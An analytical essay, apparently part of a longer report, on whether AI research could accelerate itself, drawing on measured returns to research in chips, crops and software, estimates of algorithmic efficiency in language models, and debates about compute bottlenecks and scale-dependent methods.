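Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a comment on the working paper, objects to treating exponential growth as normal. By its count, chips had become more than 30 million times denser, so the next doubling added vastly more transistors than the early ones had. Using the working paper's dates, density rose about three-million-fold between 1971 and 2014. In absolute terms, each researcher was adding around 160,000 times as much density a year as in 1971. Research became less productive only when measured by percentage growth, but that is the relevant measure for a feedback loop.

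The same figures imply that r, the returns to research, was about 5, since density doubled about 21 times while yearly effort doubled just over four times. The Intel-only measure gives more than 2.5. Both values are well above 1, the threshold in the simple model where a technology supplies all of its own research effort. Chips did not fit that model, because people still did much of the design work, even with help from computers. Research effort rose 18-fold, rather than rising three-million-fold as density did.

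Under the Jones law with r at 5 and λ at 1, each doubling would have taken 57 per cent as long as the last if research effort had risen in proportion to density. Starting from a two-year doubling, infinitely many doublings would have occurred in less than five years. No manufacturer could have built new factories at that pace, but the calculation shows that slow growth in research effort was enough to keep Moore's law from accelerating, even though returns to research were high.

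### Crops, medicine and the wider economy

Chips are an unusually favourable case. The figures below are from the working paper, and "research productivity" means percentage growth per researcher. In the last column, λ is set to 1, so r = 1/β.

| Field | Period | Research effort | Research productivity | β | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip density | 1971–2014 | up 18-fold | down 18-fold | 0.2 | 5 |
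| Cotton yields | 1969–2009 | up 11-fold | down 4-fold | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| US economy | since the 1930s | up 23-fold | down 41-fold | 3.4 | 0.3 |
| Soybean yields | 1969–2009 | up 23-fold | down 19-fold | 6.3 | 0.16 |
| Wheat yields | 1969–2009 | up 6-fold | down 12-fold | 6.8 | 0.15 |
| Corn yields | 1969–2009 | up 23-fold | down 52-fold | 7.2 | 0.14 |

Yields of these crops roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015, growing about 1.5 per cent a year on average. The crop rows include only research on better seeds. When the economists add research on pests and weeds, research productivity still falls over time for corn, soybeans and wheat, but by less, and it rises for cotton.

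Medical research became less productive too, though not from the start. The economists measured its output in years of life saved and its input in published clinical trials. In 1985 each cancer trial went with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people. By 2006 that had fallen to just over one. Between 1975 and the mid-1980s, however, productivity had risen substantially. A field can apparently get easier for a while, perhaps when a new method opens it up, before it gets harder again. (New drugs also took more research each, although approvals recovered somewhat after 2007.)

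The selection of cases limits how far these results generalise. As Erdil and colleagues point out, Bloom and his co-authors kept only cases where they could match a technology to the research behind it. They left out the falling price of light because generators, compact fluorescent bulbs and LEDs had all contributed to it, and they couldn't assemble a single data series covering all that research. The sample may therefore under-represent technologies that advance by one invention replacing another, which are the most likely to escape diminishing returns.

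*Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?* (Alston and Pardey, 2022) criticises the economists' method of dividing each year's growth by the number of researchers in that year. Research may take years to produce results, and the knowledge it adds can raise productivity for a long time before going out of date. When the number of researchers is rising quickly, the count includes many whose work has not yet affected growth, which makes research look less productive. Such a delay could explain part of the decline, but it seems unlikely to explain an 18-fold change in an industry that brought out new generations of chips every few years.

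A more basic challenge came from *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026), which followed the patents of all US firms over 45 years. It found that patents per unit of research spending had risen, and that the link between a firm's patents and its productivity growth had stayed fairly steady, but that the growth patents did not account for had declined. The paper therefore attributes the slowdown to something other than a shortage of ideas. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* makes a similar case and suggests that ideas have become harder to sell.

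Patents are an imperfect measure of ideas. Erdil and colleagues warn that changes in patent law can alter how many patents firms file without any change in research. The 2025 version of *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* partly addresses this concern, since it found little evidence of a general decline in high-quality patents either. The paper does little to weaken the chip result, because Bloom and colleagues measured chip progress directly by counting transistors, whereas a patent can represent a large or a small step.

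The dispute matters for AI because each view implies a different bottleneck. *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, an essay from the Economic Innovation Group, a US think tank, notes that if Bloom and colleagues are right, the remedy for slow growth is more and better researchers, which AI might provide. If Fort and colleagues are right, a surge of AI researchers could produce many inventions but do less for the economy. AI could still improve AI, though, because a company can use a better training method without selling it.

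### A loop that ran for thousands of years

The feedback loop between population and technology supplied its own researchers. The economist Michael Kremer modelled it in a 1993 paper covering the period since one million BC. More people have more ideas, and everyone can use the same idea at once. Better technology then lets the same land feed more people. For most of history, population grew until it had absorbed the extra food, so incomes stayed near subsistence.

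In the simplest version, the growth rate of population is proportional to population itself:

growth rate of P = k · P

Kremer found that population had broadly followed a hyperbola over most of history, with each doubling taking half as long as the one before. He also compared regions that rising seas had cut off from one another at the end of the last ice age. By about 1500, Eurasia and Africa, which had the most people, had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, then Australia, then Tasmania.

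A loop of this kind can accelerate even when ideas quickly get harder to find. Suppose, for illustration, that output is A · P^(2/3), with the exponent below one because each extra worker on fixed land adds less than the last. A one per cent improvement in technology then feeds about three per cent more people, so research effort rises three times as fast as technology. Under the Jones law, growth then accelerates whenever r exceeds one-third. That threshold is close to the 0.3 in the table for the modern US economy, although nobody knows what r was in ancient times.

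The loop broke at the link between income and population. As incomes rose well above subsistence, families began to have fewer children. World population growth peaked at about 2 per cent a year in the 1960s and has since fallen below 1 per cent. Richer societies no longer produced proportionately more people, which was enough to end the hyperbola, including the version that reached infinity in 2026, whether or not ideas were running out. Income per person in the United States kept growing at a fairly steady rate, while research effort there rose 23-fold after the 1930s. Much of that rise came from devoting a larger share of the economy to research, which can't continue indefinitely.

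David Roodman, an economist then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, returned to the question in 2020 with estimates of world output going back 12,000 years. He added random shocks to a model that allows hyperbolic growth and fitted it to these estimates. The central projection reached infinity around 2047, though growth in recent decades had been slower than the model predicted. Roodman took the infinity as a sign that the world economy is unstable over long periods, not as a literal forecast. The data for ancient times are rough guesses, and a good fit to total output doesn't show whether greater wealth still produces more researchers.

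*Where I have landed on "ideas getting harder to find"* is more optimistic. It accepts that ideas get harder to find but argues that people's ability to find them has usually grown even faster, so the slowdown of the last 50 years is the exception. That is true of the very long run. But on Kremer's account, much of the earlier acceleration came from a growing population, so that acceleration is a poor guide to a period when population growth is falling.

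### Whether AI should follow the same pattern

These records support an argument that AI will level off, or at least never run away. Technologies have mostly improved at steady rates, and where researchers could measure effort, it usually had to grow to sustain those rates. Warship size and world population seemed to be running away, but that runaway growth ended. Genewein and colleagues, who take recursive improvement seriously, agree that friction and limits normally bend hyperbolic growth into an S-curve. They also allow that AI might prove to be what Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call a "normal technology", with effects no larger than those of the internet or the smartphone.

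One counterargument is that earlier technologies did not supply their own researchers. People bred each new variety of corn, and although denser chips helped design the next ones, people still did most of the research, and their numbers grew slowly. AI systems could do the research, and a company can run more of them as soon as they become cheaper to run. On this view, the best precedent is the period before birth rates fell, when economic growth produced more people to have ideas, though copying a program takes far less time than raising a child.

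The reply succeeds only if efficiency raises research effort enough, and returns to research stay high enough, for progress to accelerate. If returns are like those in chips, a fairly weak link from efficiency back to effort would be enough, but if they are like those in corn, effort would have to rise about seven times as fast as efficiency.

The argument from history can hold even if AI keeps improving, as long as better AI speeds up research too little, or research yields too little improvement, for progress to sustain itself. Its supporters could point to an input that AI can't multiply, such as factories or time for experiments, or to returns that fall quickly once the easier discoveries are gone. The number of earlier technologies whose progress didn't sustain itself adds little to their case, because the same shortage of human researchers held most of them back.

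World population is the more serious precedent for both sides. It shows that a feedback loop that supplies its own researchers can accelerate for thousands of years, and that it can end for a reason that has little to do with how hard ideas are to find. One example is too few to tell how often such loops end, or how soon.

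## How fast software improves and how quickly returns to research fall

Returns to research ranged from about 5 for chips to about 0.14 for corn, and it matters for AI whether software is more like chips or corn. Programmers made algorithms faster for decades before language models existed, and several researchers have measured the speedups.

### Algorithms before language models

*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Katja Grace, 2013) examined logic puzzles known as satisfiability (SAT) problems, board games, the factoring of large numbers, physics simulations, optimisation problems such as scheduling, and machine learning. The gains from better algorithms were generally 50 to 100 percent as large as those from better hardware. The algorithmic gains mostly came in small steps, and progress was fairly smooth over the years. Grace noted that some of the examples were well known because they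 had improved so much.

For *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (2021), Yash Sherry and Neil Thompson gathered 113 families of algorithms from textbooks and research papers. About half of the families had improved little or not at all, while 14 per cent had improved enough to transform how people could use them. Sherry and Thompson also found that, on problems with a million items, between 30 and 43 per cent of the families had improved faster than hardware, according to *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024).

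A better algorithm often speeds up larger problems more. Suppose an old method takes n² steps to process n items and a new one takes n times the base-2 logarithm of n. The new method is about 100 times as fast with a thousand items and about 50,000 times as fast with a million.

Progress can also slow within a field. Linear programming is a technique for finding the best use of limited resources, such as trucks or factory time. According to studies that Ho and colleagues review, one commercial program for it became more than 1,000 times as fast between 1988 and 1995, doubling in speed about every eight months. Between about 2001 and 2020, better algorithms made such programs only nine times as fast, a doubling roughly every six years. The studies used different programs and test problems, and the later one found that the biggest advance was in solving problems that previously could not be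 solved. Still, the field seems to have used up its easier gains.

### Measured rates for AI

The 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues is the standard early estimate for language models. It uses 231 models from 2012 to 2023 whose performance at predicting text was on record. A model's prediction error falls as it gets more parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and more training text. The researchers assumed that better methods make each parameter and each word of text count for more every year. In simplified form, they fitted

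error = a / (N · e^(g·t))^x + b / (D · e^(h·t))^y

where *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the amount of text and *t* is the year. The rates *g* and *h* describe how fast better methods stretch each of them, and the other letters are constants. Training compute is roughly proportional to N times D, so algorithmic efficiency grows at the rate g + h.

The compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This means efficiency grew about 2.7-fold a year, usually rounded to threefold. The researchers found no strong evidence that the rate had changed over the period. They estimated that extra compute accounted for 60 to 95 per cent of the improvement in performance, and better algorithms for the rest.

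The 700-fold fall between 2019 and 2026 in the training needed to match GPT-2 averages about 2.5-fold a year. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach finds only about 1.6-fold a year when the data and model size stay fixed. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho's best guess is tenfold a year. That figure includes post-training, the stages after a model has learned to predict text, such as practice on problems with checkable answers.

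| What the estimate covers | Yearly growth in efficiency | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Training with data and model size fixed | 1.6-fold | Gundlach |
| Matching GPT-2, 2019–2026 | 2.5-fold | Cunningham and colleagues |
| Predicting text, 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold (1.8 to 6.3) | Ho and colleagues |
| Modern models across many benchmarks | 6-fold | Genewein and colleagues |
| All stages of training | 10-fold (2 to 50) | Epoch AI |

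*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments might restrain advanced AI, cites a range of 3- to 60-fold. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates that agree closely, with halving times of 8, 6 and 7½ months, but their agreement is weaker support than it seems because they are estimates of somewhat different things. One concerns the compute needed for training, another is a guess by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and the third comes from the prices of running openly available models.

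### What goes into the residual

Researchers cannot observe algorithmic efficiency directly, so, as Cunningham and colleagues explain, they usually infer it as a residual, the improvement that extra compute does not account for. If a developer uses ten times as much compute as two years ago and gets a model that would have needed 90 times as much under the old methods, the residual is ninefold over two years, or threefold a year.

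The residual also includes anything else that makes models better, such as better training data. One way to get such data is distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of a larger model's performance with about 3 per cent of its training compute. This apparent gain of more than thirtyfold leaves out the compute used to train the larger model.

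Ho doubts that new algorithms alone could explain a tenfold yearly gain in efficiency. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, yet their designs are not very different. Ho thinks better data explains much of the gap, along with a few methods whose benefits grow with the size of the training run. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found that two such methods accounted for most of the gains they could trace.

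The simplest way to estimate the residual is to pick a level of performance and plot the compute that successive models needed to reach it. With only a few models on each line, the estimates can be absurd. Ho mentions one of 5¹², or more than 200 million-fold, a year. In their 2025 benchmark paper, Ho and colleagues tried a similar check, but held compute fixed and measured how much capability rose each year. The increases ranged from 0.1 to 1.6 units on the paper's scale.

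Fitting a statistical model reduces the noise but adds assumptions. The 2024 model assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given date. If the developers with the most compute also had the best methods, the fit would count some of the benefit of those methods as an effect of compute. The economist Parker Whitfill has argued that errors of this sort could make the estimated growth rate too high or too low, and that the true rate might be as little as a ninth of the estimate.

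Developers also publish little about post-training, now a large part of their work. They can train models to do well on particular tests, so benchmarks may show faster progress than users get. Ho calls the evidence "pretty shoddy" but still thinks efficiency grows several-fold a year, because different methods support that estimate.

### From rates to returns

If efficiency and research effort have both grown steadily, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. These rates are logarithmic, so fourfold growth counts as two doublings. If efficiency triples each year while effort grows 2.3-fold, r is ln 3 / ln 2.3, or about 1.3.

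The value of r depends heavily on what counts as effort. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) collects several measures. The 2.3-fold figure is the growth of OpenAI's staff. If the chips used for experiments also count, effort grows about 3.2-fold a year and r falls to 0.9. Research and engineering staff across the whole sector grow only about 23 per cent a year, and using that measure gives an r above 5. The value of r depends just as much on how fast efficiency grows. With OpenAI's staff as the measure of effort, r is 0.6 if efficiency grows 1.6-fold a year and 2.8 if it grows tenfold.

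Simple division is also unreliable when growth has not settled into a steady pattern. Early in a project, easy gains can make efficiency rise faster than effort alone could sustain. Erdil and colleagues found this with Stockfish, the chess program. Its efficiency grew 55 per cent a year and the number of tests its developers ran grew 23 per cent a year, which gives an r of 2.4. When Erdil and colleagues fitted the Jones law to the whole record, they estimated r at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, so an r of 1 remains plausible.

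For four other fields, Erdil and colleagues had only one figure for efficiency growth, and they measured research effort by counting the people who published papers. They started with a very wide range of possible values and narrowed it using that figure. The table shows their results alongside later estimates that Tadepalli compares.

| Field | r | Interval | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAT solvers | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 | Erdil and colleagues |
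| Reinforcement learning (trial-and-error training) | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 | Erdil and colleagues |
| Computer vision | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 | Erdil and colleagues |
| Linear programming | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 | Erdil and colleagues |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | Erdil and colleagues |
| Several software fields | – | 1–4 | Eth and Davidson, 2025 |
| Computer vision | 1.20 | 0.40–3.60 | Davidson and Houlden, 2025 |
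| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | Ho and Whitfill, 2025 |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | Ho and Whitfill, 2025 |
| AI, mostly the cost of running it | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | Tadepalli |

(Eth and Davidson wrote the Forethought report with the toy model of AI systems writing papers. Davidson and Houlden's is a follow-up.)

Most of the central estimates of r are above 1, but nearly all the intervals include 1. The highest estimate, for SAT solvers, has weak support. Erdil and colleagues assumed that solver efficiency doubled every two years, because another study had found that algorithms contributed at least as much as hardware, and the usual doubling time for hardware was two years. The number of authors in the field also grew slowly, which raises r.

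Software seems to be well above crops and below chips. This is close to the threshold at which progress sustains itself, which makes forecasting difficult.

### Efficiency and capability as separate conditions

In the usual model, enough copies of a weak AI system can replace a strong one. Tadepalli thinks this is implausible because no number of first-year computer science students would equal one outstanding researcher. His model therefore separates progress in capability (the share of research tasks that AI can do at all) from progress in efficiency (how much work a given amount of computation yields on those tasks).

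With chips and human researchers fixed, progress accelerates only if AI's efficiency and capability both improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, research is still limited by how fast people can do the tasks that AI can't. If only capability improves, the same computation is spread over more tasks, so AI does no more work in total.

Tadepalli estimates the returns to research on AI efficiency by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by that of research staff. For efficiency, he takes a weighted average of four growth rates, with half of the weight on the falling price of running open models. The average is 0.92 a year on a logarithmic scale, or about 2.5-fold growth. Research staff grow at 0.86 on the same scale, so the estimated return is 1.07. At that rate, doubling cumulative research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, slightly more than the doubling in efficiency needed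 to sustain acceleration.

The capability estimate takes more steps:

1. METR's time horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, a growth rate of 1.93 a year.
2. Better software accounts for about 46 per cent of that growth, and more compute for the rest.
3. From the lengths of METR's tasks, Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60 per cent of the work that still needs people.
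4. Research tasks depend on one another, so shrinking the human part raises the limit on total research more than proportionately. In the model, halving it raises the limit about sixfold.

Together these give capability returns of 3.45, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.60 to 8.22.

The third step is fragile because only 15 of the tasks in the sample took people more than four hours. If the calculation includes tasks of more than one hour, the returns drop to about 1.4, which is still above the threshold. The efficiency figure is also sensitive to one estimate of only 9 per cent growth a year, which has a sixth of the weight and leaves out gains that depend on scale. Without that estimate, the efficiency returns would be about 1.26.

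To see how the uncertainties combine, Tadepalli drew 200,000 sets of values from plausible ranges. Both conditions held in 49 per cent of them. He warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, since it reflects the ranges he chose. A firmer result is that efficiency had the lower returns in 80 per cent of the draws. The outcome depended most on how fast efficiency grew. Progress accelerated in none of the fifth of draws where efficiency grew slowest, and in 85 per cent of the fifth where it grew fastest.

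The model leaves out the need for chips to run experiments, a constraint that could make acceleration less likely. It also assumes that people always do some of the tasks, so it can't describe fully automated research. It treats AI with better judgement than any human about what to try next as merely more efficient, which may understate the AI's effect.

### The 15 per cent test

Cunningham and colleagues' condition for acceleration is that the product of three terms must exceed 1. They turn this condition into a test that a company could apply to its own models.

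The economists set r to 1 because efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year. They use the Epoch Capabilities Index to estimate how capability responds to efficiency. Across models, the score rises by about 6.5 points when training compute is multiplied by *e* (about 2.72), or about 4.5 points per doubling. They assume that better algorithms raise the score as much as an equivalent amount of extra compute.

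On these figures, gaining one ECI point takes about 15 per cent more efficiency, since 1/6.5 is about 0.15. With r at 1, that requires about 15 per cent more cumulative research. For progress to sustain itself, each extra point therefore has to raise research productivity by at least 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so it would meet this threshold if adopting it made Anthropic's research 15 per cent more productive.

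They make a rough estimate of the actual gain. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made programmers any faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. In a survey Anthropic published with another recent model, Claude Mythos Preview, the company's engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, compounded. Reaching 15 per cent a point would have required a roughly tenfold gain.

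The economists think that the fourfold figure is probably too high. It also concerns only people's own work, and research depends on chips as well. They cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models. If so, and if each input matters in proportion to its cost, making people four times as productive raises total research effort only about 1.6-fold, or 3 per cent for each point.

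Other changes would have the opposite effect. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, as Ho guesses, r is about 2.1 and the threshold drops to about 7 per cent, which the original 9 per cent would exceed.

The 9 per cent is also an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues expect the value of a point to rise. They note that the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2, because the early models could hardly help with research. If the value of each point had risen in a straight line from zero over the 16 points, the latest would be worth about 17 per cent. Nobody has measured whether it did. On the published figures, the loop was probably not sustaining itself, but it may have been close.

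### Why experiments might help

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill argued in November 2025 that the debate needs experiments. They call the existing data and assumptions "shakier than most people realize" in their summary in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, a list of the group's work on the subject. Their own estimate for language models has an interval entirely above 1, but they still object because such an estimate depends on uncertain measures of both progress and effort.

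A longer record of the same kind might not help much. Staff, chips and efficiency have all been growing roughly exponentially, and when effort and efficiency grow in step, the data can be used to estimate only the ratio of λ (how much extra effort speeds up progress) to β (how fast ideas get harder to find). Erdil and colleagues show that 67 years of US economic data contain about as much information for separating the two as three independent observations would. Without a separate estimate of λ, it is hard to predict how sharp an acceleration would be.

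Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill, describe an experiment in which an AI company would randomly give its teams different numbers of researchers and different amounts of computing for experiments, then compare their progress. Random assignment would remove the doubt about cause and effect that remains even in the chess data. The experiment would be expensive, so they suggest using AI systems in place of some of the people. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the chips or both.

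Running such an experiment once would mainly show how much extra effort helps at that moment. To learn how fast ideas get harder to find, a company would have to repeat it as its software improved.

### The case for steep diminishing returns

Ramez Naam, a novelist and former Microsoft engineer, has long argued that the difficulty of building better minds rises too quickly for AI to improve itself at a runaway pace. In his 2014 essay *Why AIs Won't Ascend in the Blink of an Eye*, he reasoned that creating a mind of intelligence 2 is probably more than twice as hard as creating a mind of intelligence 1.

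This is close to saying that r is below 1. Suppose that building a mind of intelligence *x* takes x² units of research in total, and that a mind does research in proportion to its intelligence. Then r is 0.5. Going from 1 to 2 takes 3 units of research and going from 2 to 4 takes 12, but the mind doing the research is only twice as capable, so the second doubling takes twice as long. If the total research grows only as x to the power of 1.1, r is about 0.9, and the slowdown is slight at first.

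One reply is that measured returns for software are mostly higher than the steep version implies. No central estimate in the table is as low as 0.5, although several intervals extend that far. Another reply is that "twice as intelligent" has no agreed meaning, unlike "half the computation for the same result". Running more copies of a system can also increase research effort, even if the copies are no smarter.

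A recent experiment gives Naam's side some support. METR had AI agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model, and compared their progress with human contributors' progress. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their returns fell much faster than people's, and they made little further progress after spending a few thousand dollars per run. The curve of the agents' progress against spending came from only one run.

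Two of the experimenters, Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty, compare this to picking apples. An AI system quickly picks all the fruit it can reach, and more time doesn't extend its reach. But a more capable system may reach higher branches, so continued progress depends on how much fruit each new model can reach that the last one couldn't.

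## Whether AI research can speed up without more computing power

Even an AI system that could reach every branch of research would have to find out which of its ideas work. Researchers can rarely tell from theory whether a new training method will help, so they need computing power to train models with and without it and compare the results.

Suppose AI gives a company the equivalent of ten times as many researchers but no more chips. The company could then propose ten times as many experiments but run no more than before. How much faster research goes depends on how far extra thinking can make up for the experiments the company can't run.

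### Thinking in place of experiments

Economists describe this kind of trade-off with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution (CES):

F = [γ · K^ρ + (1 − γ) · L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

*F* is total research effort, which replaces *E* in the Jones law. *K* is research compute, *L* is labour, whether human or AI, and *γ* (gamma) is the weight on compute. *σ* (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution, or how easily one input can replace the other. When *σ* is 0, the two inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like lorries and drivers. When *σ* is 1, the formula becomes K^γ · L^(1−γ), which economists call Cobb–Douglas.

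Both inputs have equal weights and start at 1 in this example. If σ is 1, multiplying labour by ten raises output to √10, or about 3.2. If σ is 0.5, then ρ is −1 and output rises to 1/(0.5 + 0.5/10), or about 1.8. More labour shrinks only the second term in the denominator, so output can never exceed 1/0.5 = 2.

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Output with 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times | Ceiling |
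|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | none |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | none |

The 0.7 figure is an estimate for labour and capital in US manufacturing. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) reports that economists' estimates for the wider economy range from about 0.45 to 0.87, so all imply a ceiling.

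The ceiling limits the speed of research, not how good the software can get. But once research is near the ceiling, extra AI labour adds almost nothing, and progress slows as ideas get harder to find. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) gives the conditions for explosive growth on a fixed stock of chips. If σ is above 1, r only has to exceed 1, as in the simple model. If σ is exactly 1, r must exceed 1/(1 − γ), which is 2 with equal weights. If σ is below 1, growth can explode only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider this implausible because human researchers alone could then set off an explosion.

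With an elasticity slightly below 1, progress could still accelerate temporarily, but the r required for acceleration keeps rising. If σ is 0.83 and the weights are equal, r has to exceed 2 at the start, 2.6 once labour has grown tenfold and 5 once it has grown a thousandfold.

Ho and Whitfill estimate that compute takes about two-thirds of AI companies' research spending. In the middle case, where σ is 1, that share is also the weight on compute, so only about a third of any growth in AI labour turns into growth in research effort. Progress would then sustain itself only if r were above about 3, and most central estimates of r for software lie between 1 and 2. Ho and Whitfill's r of 1.89 for language models falls to 0.63 after this adjustment, and all their other estimates also fall below 1.

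### One data set and two opposite answers

Whitfill and Wu also tried to measure σ for AI research itself, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year.

The method estimates σ from how companies respond to prices. If compute gets cheaper relative to researchers, a company that wants the most research for its money will buy more compute per researcher. When the relative price halves, the company doubles its compute per researcher if σ is 1, quadruples it if σ is 2 and raises it by 41 per cent if σ is 0.5. The estimate of σ is therefore the slope of a line relating compute per researcher to the ratio of wages to compute prices, both on logarithmic scales.

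In this baseline version, Whitfill and Wu found a σ of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. Compute had become much cheaper relative to researchers, and the companies had responded by spending a growing share of their money on it, as they would if compute and labour were good substitutes.

The second version assumes that useful experiments must be close in size to the largest training runs. It replaces research compute with the number of such experiments a company can afford, which is research compute divided by the compute of its training runs. If the price of a calculation halves while the largest run grows fourfold, one of these experiments costs twice as much. By this measure, experiments had become more expensive relative to researchers, yet companies still spent a growing share on them, as they would if researchers could not replace experiments. The estimate of σ was −0.10 (standard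 error 0.18). The model does not allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0. At σ = 0, adding researchers without adding experiments contributes nothing.

Data from the same companies therefore support both almost unrestricted substitution and no substitution. The baseline rests on somewhat better data, but accounting for the size of training runs completely changed the result, which should not have changed at all if the baseline were the right model.

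The data are rough in both versions. Whitfill and Wu took staff numbers from a business database, filled gaps in wages with job advertisements and salary websites, and guessed which chips each company was renting. They had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, a ratio that a press report had given for OpenAI in 2024. The estimate that final training runs took only a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute that year implies that research used about nine times as much compute as those runs. Using the wrong ratio would do no harm if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody has shown that it did. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, now call the findings inconclusive.

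### Smaller and better-chosen experiments

Forethought's main reply is that research needs experiments, and needs compute only to run them. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments on models of a given capability. Because both inputs double, research effort doubles whatever the value of σ, and the condition for acceleration is again that r is above 1.

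Better algorithms don't allow more experiments if the experiments have to keep pace with the largest models. They make compute go further in experiments and training runs equally, so the number of near-frontier experiments stays the same. Researchers could get round that by learning from smaller models. If a test at a thousandth of full size is reliable enough, a company can run a thousand times as many. But Whitfill and Wu note that a fixed reduction in the size of experiments does not change the condition for an intelligence explosion. To change it, AI would have to keep getting better at predicting how large models will perform from tests on small ones.

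Forethought also argues that near-frontier experiments can't have been a tight bottleneck. Training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of such experiments the world could run fell sharply over the past decade, but algorithmic progress didn't slow down.

A comment on the LessWrong copy of *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* makes a related objection to low values of σ. Compute for AI experiments grew by about eight orders of magnitude in 13 years, while labour in frontier research grew by three or four. When σ is low, the scarcer input limits progress. If compute was scarcer at the start, labour may well be scarcer now, and adding many more AI researchers would then help a great deal, at least for a time.

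More intelligent researchers could also get more out of their experiments by choosing better ones and stopping hopeless ones early. Estimates from manufacturing miss this effect because they describe factories adding more workers of the same kind. Forethought cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone at a company were as good as its best employee instead of its median one. The median guess was six times faster. These are only eight guesses, but judgement is plausibly the best substitute for chips that AI could supply, and the hardest to do without if AI lacks it.

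Forethought concludes that σ is probably between 0.83 and 1, which means a shortage of compute would severely limit progress only after labour had grown by several orders of magnitude. It gives a 10 to 40 per cent chance that effective compute for training could rise 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware. It bases these numbers on conversations with researchers and on its judgement that a low ceiling is implausible. Its doubts about the manufacturing estimates are convincing, because nobody has tested a CES function over changes this large, but they justify uncertainty about σ more than they support any particular value near 1.

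### Methods that pay off only at large scale

The argument from steady progress also assumes that the measured gains in efficiency came from new discoveries, but much of the improvement may have come from using a few old discoveries at larger and larger scale.

Gundlach and colleagues tried to reconstruct the 22,000-fold rise in training efficiency that others had estimated for 2012 to 2023. They removed or replaced one improvement at a time in a small Transformer, the type of model behind modern language models, and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same performance. Most improvements had saved less than half the compute, and their savings overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains suggested that the modern Transformer was 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, the older design it replaced, but the measured gain was only 7.9-fold. Even after they added published estimates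 for better data and other methods they had not tested, the total gain at small scale was about 76-fold.

They then trained both designs at several sizes. The Transformer's advantage grew with scale, from about 8-fold at a modest level of performance to 29-fold at a better one. Extrapolating this trend to the compute of a large 2023 model gave a 352-fold gain from the change of design. Another 3.7-fold came from a 2022 correction to how developers divide compute between a larger model and more training text, which also matters more at large scale. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes made up 88 per cent of the gains the researchers could account for.

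If a company keeps training Transformers of the same design, each with more compute than the last, its efficiency compared with LSTMs appears to grow by 63 per cent a year, even without any new inventions. This apparent growth stops once compute stops growing.

Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with the formula

C = min(A, T) · T

where *C* is capability, *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is training compute. If T is 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100. Raising A further, even to 1,000, leaves it at 100. Automated researchers could produce brilliant algorithms and still have to wait for the chips to use them.

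Algorithms that help only large models could also be hard to find, because they look unimpressive in small tests. Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* treats this as a key point of disagreement about whether software alone could produce an explosion. If the important advances show up only at scale, small experiments are a poor replacement for large ones.

But the evidence for the extreme case is thin. Epoch AI points out that the experiments used between 10¹³ and 10¹⁸ calculations, while the conclusions extend to about 10²³. The study also leaves out recent training methods and doesn't directly test the effect of better data. Capabilities improved in the year to early 2026 without much growth in training compute, which is hard to explain if progress depends on scale.

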